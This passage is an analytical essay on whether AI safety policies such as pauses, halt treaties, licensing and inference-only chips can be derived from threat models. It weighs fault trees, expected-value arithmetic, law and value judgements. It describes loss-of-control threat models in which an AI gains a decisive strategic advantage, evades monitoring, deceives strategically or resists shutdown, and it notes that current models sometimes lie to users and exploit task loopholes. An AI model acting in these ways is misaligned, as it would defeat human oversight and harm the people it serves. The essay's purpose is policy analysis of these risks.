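# Can AI safety policy be derived from threat models, or does it need separate political judgement?

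## What is a threat model, and what would it mean to derive a policy from one?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, international agreements and company commitments meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the debate about it concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse, with human extinction as the extreme case. Writing on catastrophic risk often describes how AI could cause a catastrophe and recommends that governments stop or license the training of more capable systems, keep powerful AI in few hands, or prepare society to absorb the damage. People disagree about whether the recommendation follows from the description alone or also rests on judgements about values, acceptable risk, legitimate authority and political feasibility that no study of AI systems could supply.

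A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Companies that build the most capable AI systems routinely write them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the most common ones, in which a company's products help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat" suggests an attacker and some AI risks have no clear one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, keeps the older term for any structured mapping of how AI-related risks may materialise, which is the sense used here.

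A threat model contains less information than a risk estimate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. It likens the "threat model" of AI writing to the hazardous event. On that reading, someone can describe a threat in full without saying how probable it is.

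### Two pathways, step by step

Chin maps a biological case of misuse. A developer builds and releases a biological design tool, a specialised AI system for work in biology. Someone malicious obtains it, uses it to help design a dangerous agent, then produces and releases the agent. People fall ill and die, possibly in a pandemic. In this case, AI only helps with steps that already exist, which the field calls "uplift". As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting a new route to such a weapon, and studies disagreed about how much chatbots alone contribute.

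In a threat model, the conditions an attack requires matter as much as its steps. The 2001 anthrax attack killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store purified spores. If AI supplies that knowledge, more people could carry out such an attack, though they would still need the equipment.

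Loss of control is the threat model in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer stop. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, give a version with five steps:

1. People build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own hardware or software.
2. The seed AI produces successively more intelligent AIs, a process known as takeoff.
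3. The takeoff results in a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.
4. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world.
5. It uses that advantage in a way that causes a global catastrophe.

The sequence doesn't require the AI to be hostile. Barrett and Baum cite Steve Omohundro's argument that a goal as simple as playing chess well could end in catastrophe if the system hoarded the world's resources to play better.

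Ten years later, analysts describe the danger in terms that are easier to test. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) splits it into three factors: a motive that diverges from what people intended, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade 19 studies that looked for eight properties taken from the threat models, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible" for systems available up to mid-2025, and state that this grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They add that those systems are already a generation behind the frontier, and that a realistic test for the most dangerous properties may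 be one that no responsible researcher could run.

A slower variant involves no takeoff. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) sketch how people could hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose agency, and then lose any realistic means of restoring it. They insist that each step needs its own argument. For example, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that it could cause extinction, because human populations are scattered and some would adapt. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

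### Drawing the pathway as a fault tree

Engineers have drawn pathways of this kind for half a century. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale application was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree starts from the outcome that people want to avoid, the "top event", and works down to the events and conditions that could combine to produce it. Under an AND gate every item must hold. Under an OR gate one item is enough. Here is a shortened version of Barrett and Baum's tree:

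```
A superintelligence causes a global catastrophe
└─ AND
   ├─ It gains a decisive advantage over humanity
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Superintelligence from takeoff is possible
   │     ├─ People create a seed AI
   │     │  └─ OR
   │     │     ├─ a seed AI of novel design
   │     │     ├─ a whole brain emulation
   │     │     └─ some other kind
   │     └─ Containment fails
   └─ It acts unsafely
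      └─ AND
         ├─ Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ It does not make its own goals safe
         └─ Nothing deters it
```

Six conditions must all hold before the catastrophe occurs, so making any one of them false blocks the pathway. One of the six has an OR gate beneath it, because any of three kinds of seed AI would satisfy it. A regulator who prevented every whole brain emulation (a copy of a human brain in software) would leave people free to build another kind. Analysts look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the catastrophe. This tree has three, one for each kind of seed AI, and the other five conditions appear in all of them. Making any one of those five false would therefore block every route in the tree. One of the five, that superintelligence from takeoff is possible at all, is presumably beyond anyone's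 power to change, which leaves four.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two gates differ. Suppose each of the six conditions under the AND gate has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability of the catastrophe is then 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If each probability is 0.5, it is under 2 per cent. Halving any one of the six probabilities also halves the total. For an OR gate over three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Closing one route entirely still leaves a 19 per cent chance, and more if the people who would have taken that route switch to another.

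Barrett and Baum put no numbers in their own tree because they thought many of the quantities too uncertain. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear method depends on engineers being able to list in advance the ways a system can fail, which they largely cannot do for general-purpose AI. Even the gates are open to doubt. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they use "and". People need both safeguards to work if "or" is right, but only one if "and" is right. For some of the measures meant to make an AI's goals safe, they labelled the gates "AND/OR?".

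### Where a policy could cut the chain

The tree does at least identify points where policies could act, and Barrett and Baum match interventions to several of them. Review boards could address the creation of a seed AI by disallowing risky projects or steering funds away from them. Confinement, which means building a system so that it can hardly affect the outside world, applies to the containment node. Chin sorts measures by where they act along the pathway. In the biological case, an upstream measure reduces what the design tool can do, and a downstream measure makes a pandemic less likely or less severe.

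The policies now in dispute fall into five families:

- A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable AI systems, and a halt is a stop with no set end.
- Thresholds with set responses, which the Safety Report discusses under the name of "if-then" commitments, fix in advance a level of estimated risk or measured capability at which a developer must take a particular step, such as restricting access.
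- Licensing and inspection oblige a developer to get permission before training or releasing a system, and give outsiders the right to check what it has built.
- Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance by protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft.
- Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, whatever the source of the harm.

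Resilience is the only approach that doesn't involve changing or controlling the AI systems themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes this approach by planning how to respond after control has slipped. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and focuses mainly on strengthening the human systems that people need to survive and flourish. It treats what humans have become unable to do as more important than an AI's capabilities.

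### The argument in full

Finding a place to cut is still some way short of recommending the cut. Written out, the argument from a threat model to a policy runs as follows:

Premise 1: This pathway to catastrophe is likely enough to call for action.

Premise 2: This policy would cut the pathway.

Premise 3: The gain from cutting the pathway outweighs the costs of the policy.

Premise 4: Some body may rightly impose the policy.

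Premise 5: That body can carry the policy out.

Conclusion: That body should adopt the policy.

A threat model supplies part of premise 1 and much of premise 2. The rest comes from bridging premises, which are claims about values, costs, authority or feasibility that connect a threat model to a recommendation.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as "enough", which a threat model alone does not settle. A threat model describes the pathway and, with good data, might yield a probability, but an analyst who estimates a 2 per cent probability has not shown that 2 per cent is too high. The Safety Report treats the acceptable level of risk as a separate question. It notes that acceptable thresholds may vary between regions, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

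Threat modelling is best suited to supporting premise 2, but even there it helps only partly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step in one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but a claim about overall risk requires examining the alternative routes. The policy must also work as intended. Barrett and Baum concede that review boards would have to judge correctly which projects are risky, that a board in one country may be unable to review research in another, and that secret projects could escape notice. These are facts about institutions, which studying AI systems will not establish.

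For premise 3, the threat model describes the harm that a policy might avert but not what people would forgo. Barrett and Baum say that a good outcome from superintelligence could matter about as much as a catastrophe, partly because it could help against other global dangers. The costs in premise 3 also have to include the loss of the best alternative policy. Otherwise, when two incompatible policies are each better than doing nothing, the argument would support both. Jackson and colleagues find current catastrophic-risk analyses hard to use for setting priorities among countermeasures, fixing thresholds, and weighing one policy option against another.

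The threat model provides no support for Premise 4. Someone could know every step by which a pathogen leaves a laboratory without knowing whether a government, a treaty organisation or a company has the right to forbid the software. Premise 5 is again factual, but it depends on facts about parliaments, firms and rival states.

### Hume's gap, and why it does not end the matter

David Hume complained of a similar jump in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He remarked that moral philosophers of his day reason for a while about what is the case and then, without warning, begin to write about what ought to be. Commentators disagree about what he meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that, on the dominant twentieth-century reading, he meant that no conclusion about values validly follows from purely factual premises. On one rival reading, he meant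 only that people need some feeling of approval or disapproval, not just reasoning, to first discover virtue and vice.

The logical point is simple and does not depend on Hume's authority. In *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), the philosopher Charles Pigden explains that the conclusion of a valid deduction contains nothing of substance that was not already in the premises. For example, "Fritz has no wife" follows logically from "Fritz is a bachelor" only with the extra premise that a bachelor is a man who has no wife, though most people would make the inference without stating that premise. The argument "This system could kill everyone, so stop building it" also lacks a premise, and it is not obvious that a definition would supply it.

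Hume called the change from "is" to "ought" imperceptible, and it can be. In discussing sudden loss of control, Chin writes that developers' work "should be halted appropriately", for example when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. The paper assigns no probabilities or severities, so "appropriately" stands in for several unstated premises. Uuk and colleagues state their reasoning more openly. They argue that weak evidence calls for sustained investment in better testing because loss of control might be irreversible, while the evidence can improve. The Safety Report keeps to factual claims and puts policy recommendations outside its scope, at least in its treatment of risk management.

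Threat models may still be useful for policy. Pigden thinks philosophers make too much of Hume's point, which he regards as a truism that matters only when somebody denies it. The missing premise may be almost uncontroversial, since nearly everyone grants that human extinction would be bad. Similarly, no instruction follows from the words "landslide ahead" alone, but most drivers supply the missing premise themselves and turn round.

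The main difficulty is finding a premise that is both uncontroversial and strong enough to establish the conclusion. "Extinction is bad" is widely accepted, but together with premises 1 and 2 it gives only a reason in favour of the policy. Concluding "adopt the policy" without premises 3 to 5 would require something like "prevent extinction whatever must be sacrificed and whoever has to submit", which many people who agree that extinction is bad would reject.

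There is also less agreement about less extreme outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment among their three worst endpoints, even though humans might live on in material comfort after losing all influence over their future. Barrett and Baum assume for their tree that the existence of a dominant superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they call this assumption contestable. Someone who rejected it would need a different tree, which might not have the right-hand branch, because humanity's loss of control would already be the top event.

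### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that policy derives from threat models can therefore mean different things. The strongest version is that the recommendation follows from the analysis alone. Hume's point rules this out, and probably few people would defend it if it were stated explicitly.

A more moderate claim is that the policy follows once we add a value that hardly anyone disputes, such as that extinction would be terrible. This could well be true if a pathway were nearly certain to end in extinction, only one policy would block it, and that policy were cheap, practicable and within governments' existing powers. Premises 3 to 5 would then hold on almost any set of values that people actually have. Advocates of a halt reason in roughly this way. The moderate claim fails wherever two people could accept the same threat model, agree that extinction would be terrible, and still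 favour different policies without either making an error of fact or logic.

The weakest claim is that the analysis only narrows the options, by ruling out policies that affect no condition on the pathway and identifying where intervention is still possible. For a sudden loss of control, Chin's measures mostly apply upstream, before the superintelligence exists. For a gradual one, in which capable AI displaces human workers until people lose their autonomy, Chin finds upstream measures difficult because the hazard, AI that is good at many tasks, is "largely desirable". Chin turns instead to how society integrates AI and how people without work would meet their needs. But "largely desirable" is a judgement about what such systems are worth, and someone who did not share it would reconsider the upstream measures.

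## How do advocates of a halt argue from the danger to the policy?

Advocates of a halt come closer than anyone else in the debate to deriving a policy from a danger and one value that hardly anyone disputes. Their best-known text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if building superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who build it, nobody should build it.

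MIRI's governance researchers have since turned that conclusion into a draft treaty. In a 2026 conference paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the book's claim that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. They ask what governments should do about it.

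Their case for the danger starts from how AI systems are made. Developers don't write a modern system's behaviour line by line but train it by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody can install a chosen goal in the result. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. These advocates expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They do not claim to prove this, but they offer "general intuitions" for thinking that success is far from guaranteed, and they hold that this is enough to justify a halt.

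"Almost certain death" and "success is far from guaranteed" are very different claims, and the argument for a halt changes with them.

### When death is nearly certain

Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it does better whatever the answer to some open question. Usually the question is about facts, such as whether it will rain. In the argument for a halt, it is about whose values should guide the choice:

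1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. Dead people get none of the wealth, cures or national power that they hoped it would bring.
3. If nobody builds it, people keep at least some of what they value.
4. So, on nearly any set of values, it is better that nobody builds it.

The conclusion holds for both a nationalist who wants his country to win the AI race and a doctor who wants new cures, because neither can get what they want if humanity dies out. A few people would dissent, such as those who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, but everyone else can accept the argument without first settling a moral dispute.

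At this level of certainty, most of the other bridging premises need almost no further argument. A halt gives up very little, since nobody would live to enjoy any benefits of superintelligence. Nearly every theory of government also allows the state to stop one person from killing others. But the certainty does not settle whether states could enforce a halt, or do so without causing something comparably bad, such as a war between nuclear powers. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* places the hard questions here, in whether particular forms of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

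Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each would be better off if all of them stopped but none wants to stop alone. This makes sense only if the companies' leaders think they might survive winning the race, because a leader convinced that the company's own system would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. The race continues partly because these leaders believe the danger is well short of certain, so an argument that starts from near-certain catastrophe will not persuade them.

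### What changes at 10 per cent

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They argue that this is already far too high, so the case for the draft treaty does not depend on extinction being nearly certain.

The dominance argument weakens as the probability of extinction falls. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Let *G* be the gain if it goes well and *L* the loss if it causes extinction, both compared with a world in which nobody builds it. Building has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *G*/*L* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

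| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Building has the higher expected value only if the gain from success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99 times the loss from extinction |
| 90% | 9 times the loss |
| 50% | the loss |
| 10% | one-ninth of the loss |
| 1% | one ninety-ninth of the loss |

If the chance of AI causing extinction were 99 per cent, hardly anyone's values would favour building it, but at 10 per cent the answer depends on people's values. Suppose two people accept the 10 per cent figure and agree that extinction would be terrible. One thinks that ending most disease and poverty would be worth an eighth of what extinction would destroy, so she should favour building. The other thinks it would be worth a twentieth, so he should oppose it. Neither has made an error of fact or logic. At 10 per cent, then, the danger and a shared belief that extinction would be terrible are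 not enough to establish that AI development should halt.

The algebra is in some ways unfair to advocates of a halt. It assumes that people should maximise expected value, which many would refuse to do when everyone's life is at stake. It also compares building now with never building, whereas MIRI wants to wait until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. To be fair, it should compare the risk that waiting removes with the harm that the delay causes. How large that harm is depends partly on how people weigh those who would die during the delay against those not yet born.

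Scher and colleagues argue from the danger to a halt by appealing to consistency. They write that accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". Governments already take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, as in the nuclear industry. This is a strong argument against anyone who supports nuclear safety rules, but it is still a claim about how much risk is acceptable, based on decisions that societies made about other dangers.

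It also falls slightly short of a halt, because nuclear regulators generally license reactors rather than forbid them. Scher and colleagues get from strict control to a halt by adding the factual premise that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, no applicant could meet the conditions for a licence, and a strict licensing system would amount to a halt until someone could.

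The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform humans at all tasks would have an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. Most respondents must have given a lower figure, and people might survive some extremely bad outcomes. Yet on TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, Scher described the median view among researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He may have had a different survey question in mind. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which need not mean extinction. The appeal to consistency would still hold at a much lower estimate, because few people would let any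 other industry run even a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone.

### Ruling out the alternatives

MIRI also argues by elimination. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), calls a halt "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction". According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agenda compares four trajectories. In the one it favours, countries together develop an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which could later lead to a halt. In the others, the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide, governments mostly leave companies alone, or countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

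The argument for a halt works by elimination, so it depends on the reasons for rejecting each alternative. Advocates reject the alternatives mainly because they think somebody would still build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe. Someone who thinks alignment research could succeed in time would not have to reject them all. An off switch is easier to justify than a halt, because a government could want the ability to stop AI development without having decided that the present risk is too high.

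The draft treaty shows how much a halt would involve. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that the authors describe as near the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training a model like it would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving AI while staying under the limit. The United States and China would lead the coalition and could use economic sanctions against countries that refused to join.

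Threat models cannot determine those numbers. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and open some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the world faces more such routes on its present course. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that racing towards superintelligence is riskier still.

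Advocates of a halt such as MIRI insist that it must cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions how much the United States would lose by slowing down alone. It puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from the leading American companies' models and methods. A slower American industry would give them less to learn from, so it might keep more of its lead than people expect. This supports slowing down without waiting for a treaty, but it does little to rebut MIRI, because Chinese companies could still overtake an American industry that stopped for decades.

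### Too much regulation or too little

Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that much more is at stake in regulating AI too little than in regulating it too much. Her argument is that a society that regulates too much loses some years of growth and medical progress but can later loosen the rules, whereas if it regulates too little, everyone may die.

An asymmetry like this makes the exact probability of catastrophe less important. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the harm from strict regulation. Strict regulation would then have the better expected result if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who disagree widely about the danger could all accept that regulation would reduce the chance by at least that much.

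Grace also thinks a stop would probably not become permanent, and the asymmetry depends on this. A permanent stop would give up every benefit that advanced AI could bring, so the loss from too much regulation would be enormous too. Critics think a stop has a real chance of becoming permanent. They argue that the longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in capabilities when it ends, so a society that foresees the jump may keep extending the pause.

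Whether a stop ends also depends on its terms. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a practical version of that prohibition and expect it might last decades. Such a prohibition has no end date, and a minority of sceptical scientists or a wary public could prolong it indefinitely. Grace's claim therefore seems more plausible for a pause with a fixed end than for the halt MIRI proposes.

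Strict regulation could also do irreversible harm. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control" of AI the biggest danger because AI will filter all the information people receive. If a halt raised the chance of lasting tyranny, people would have to compare two disasters, and the size of one would no longer be enough to decide the policy.

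In July 2026, amid a dispute over slowing AI down, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separates the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to address those risks. Only the third claim is about policy, and someone could accept the first two and reject it.

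In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think-tank researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but less clear evidence that automation would speed up AI capabilities or pose severe risks. They are unsure that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, especially since governments might regulate badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would leave little to regret even if the danger proved unlikely, such as better technology for verifying agreements. Advocates of a halt would answer that these preparations will not protect anyone if the danger arrives before they are ready.

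### "Pause, but not yet"

Many people who accept that AI may require a pause would rather delay it. They expect more advanced AI to help with safety research during the pause. They also fear that the public will tolerate only one short pause, or will turn against AI safety if a pause comes early and no disaster follows.

Grace replies that nobody can stop AI development the moment a pause becomes necessary, because arranging one takes time and the systems keep improving in the meantime. By the time people are confident that current models are dangerous, it will be very late to begin. She also expects one pause to make another easier, since governments will have built the machinery and the public will have seen that institutions can restrain the technology. This second argument is weaker, because although governments learned a good deal from restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic, the restrictions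 also created opponents who might resist the next set.

A formal model partly supports her. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares 12-month pauses that a developer could start at different dates. The developer runs some risk for as long as it holds an AI system, and the monthly risk is higher for a more capable system. In the paper's scenario, pausing at the start adds only 0.0282 to the measure of accumulated risk, because the early system is fairly safe to hold, and reduces later risk by 0.201. The net benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and reaches zero for a pause starting at month 12.8. After that, a pause raises total risk, because the developer spends a year holding a system that is already dangerous.

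In the paper's model, an early pause lowers risk because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits, so the developer can catch up faster afterwards and spend less time in the riskiest stages. Many opponents of a pause regard that growth as a danger. The paper records this "compute overhang" objection from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which warns that computing power left unused under an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. The model assumes that the risk of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If faster progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after an early pause could increase the risk.

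Month 12.8 is the result of one scenario, not a real-world date. The model does show that delaying a pause can do harm beyond the lost time, which is Grace's main point. But her reasons for acting early apply to people who already want a pause at some stage, and do not show that anyone should want one.

### Does the law already require governments to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to address the risk of human extinction from AI. This offers a way to avoid arguing about values from scratch. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences. States often invoke this principle in environmental law.

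Advocates of a halt start from the claim that experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it is above zero. They then argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life gives states a positive duty to protect people from such threats. They conclude that states must regulate AI development even though the evidence is incomplete.

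The precautionary principle is a value premise. When governments do not know whether a technology is dangerous, they can mistakenly restrict something harmless or permit something deadly. Science can help estimate how likely each mistake is. The principle adds a judgement about which mistake is worse, and it puts the burden on those who want to wait for proof. Someone who cared more about lost innovation could accept every fact that Druzin and colleagues cite and still reject the principle.

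If states have already accepted a value as a legal principle, citizens can ask them to honour that commitment without having to win the moral argument again for AI. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal limits "remain debated", and governments that signed environmental treaties may deny that they agreed to anything about superintelligence.

Even if the legal argument succeeds, it supports a duty to regulate, which a state could try to meet with licensing or inspections. Justifying a halt would take a further argument that nothing milder is enough. The precautionary principle also needs a minimum level of risk, because almost any powerful technology has some chance of causing a disaster. Druzin and colleagues describe the risk as "non-trivial" as well as "non-zero", and deciding which risks are trivial is a judgement about acceptable risk. And if a halt could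 itself lead to irreversible tyranny, precaution would also count against the halt.

### A pause built into the chips

Most advocates of a halt also have to show that governments could enforce one. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" that could last about ten years. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in an interview with Nautilus. They also set out the argument with the economist Barry Eichengreen in a Mint article, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

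The plan relies on the fact that training a model requires certain operations that using a finished one, called inference, does not. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which restrict those operations. Engineers could even build an approved model's weights into the chip. People could keep using existing AI while governments registered the old training-capable chips, checked that nobody was training with them and gradually retired them. Scientists might keep some of these chips for declared research under international supervision.

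Enforcement looks possible because so few companies can make the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time* contrasts this with nuclear technology, where most essential parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. ASML makes only about 60 of the machines a year, and each costs $200 million to $400 million.

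Cheating would also require a very large operation. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips. A country that wanted to train a more advanced model in secret would have to hide an even larger operation, probably by pretending that the chips were doing ordinary inference.

The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so. It also requires a nearly complete count of existing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that inspectors can check only the chips they monitor, so they could not rule out researchers developing better algorithms in a secret data centre and using them there. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept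 this, and make the length of the pause depend partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a related problem, using the example of a proposed agreement for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. If both sides comply but their computing power keeps growing, a country that later cheats can advance faster, and its rival has less time to respond. The agreement holds only while the rival would still have enough time. Inference-only chips should ease this problem, because new chips would add little to either side's capacity for training. They might also reduce the compute overhang at the end of the pause, since few training-capable chips would be left to switch back on. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that governments could instead require companies to use all their computing power for inference.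 This would be quicker because it needs no new hardware, but the chips could still train models as soon as somebody broke or repealed the rule.

A further assumption is that the danger lies in models that nobody has trained yet. MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, restrictions on training matter less and governments need to control inference. An inference-only chip would run such a system unless someone had excluded the system from the approved list. For models already in use, *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four major providers have only partial documented procedures for slowing, suspending or ending access to AI services, including a complete shutdown in a catastrophe.

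Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause is feasible and probably sustainable, but they do not claim to have derived it from the danger, and they leave the decision to policymakers. They also warn that the companies whose models ran on the chips could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them. For someone who shares LeCun's fear of centralised control, that is a serious drawback, because whoever approved the models would help decide which AI systems the world used for the next ten years.

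## How far does the answer depend on whose lives count and how much risk people accept?

A ten-year pause would postpone any benefits of more advanced AI, including any cures it might find. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI could save many of those people, delaying it would also lead to deaths. Whether the delay is justified depends partly on whose lives count and how much risk people will accept.

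### The break-even calculation

Suppose that superintelligence will either kill everyone or end death from every other cause. If it is delayed by a year, 62 million people will die in the meantime, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

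Other assumptions about medicine, or about whose lives count, move the break-even point a long way:

| Assumptions | Lives lost to a year's delay | Lives lost to extinction | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living people count; AI would prevent all deaths | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 points |
| Only living people count; AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million | 8.2 billion | 0.076 points |
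| A trillion future people count equally; AI would prevent all deaths | 62 million | about 1 trillion | 0.006 points |

Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts future people whose existence depends on what we do now. The trillion is an arbitrary figure for how many of these future people there might be.

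Two people could disagree about whether to delay superintelligence even if they agree that it has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if companies build it this year, a 9.7 per cent chance if they build it next year, and that it will end all other deaths if it goes well. A year's delay would save 0.3 per cent of 8.2 billion people, or about 25 million lives on average, but about 62 million people would die of other causes during that year. Someone who counts only living people should therefore oppose the delay, while someone who also counts a trillion future people should support it, because 0.3 per cent of a trillion is 3 billion. Further research on AI could not settle their disagreement, since they already agree about AI.

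They would also disagree about how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Each year of waiting removes less risk than the year before, and eventually so little that everyone wants to go ahead. That happens after about 9 years on the assumptions in the first row of the table, about 31 years on those in the second, and about 55 years on those in the third.

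The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the chance that AI goes badly and does not save the 62 million people. If the chance of extinction starts at 50 per cent, launching at once would save only half of them on average, and the break-even point in the first row falls to about 0.38 points.

It also ignores how many years of life each person would gain or lose. Most people who die in a given year are old or ill, whereas extinction would kill healthy children as well. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point in the first row would fall to about 0.19 points. This correction disappears if AI would let everyone live for centuries, because extinction would then take those centuries from young and old alike.

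Some of the other omissions favour launching sooner. Advanced AI might relieve poverty and pain as well as prevent deaths, and it might protect people from wars and pandemics that could strike during a delay. Others could favour either side. In the calculation, a delay changes only the launch date, but it might also change who builds superintelligence and how carefully they do it.

### Does the case for delay rest on favouring humans?

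Many advocates of delay would choose the third row of the table. Matthew Barnett, a critic of delaying AI, argues that their usual reasoning does not entitle them to it. He reconstructs the standard case among effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, roughly as follows:

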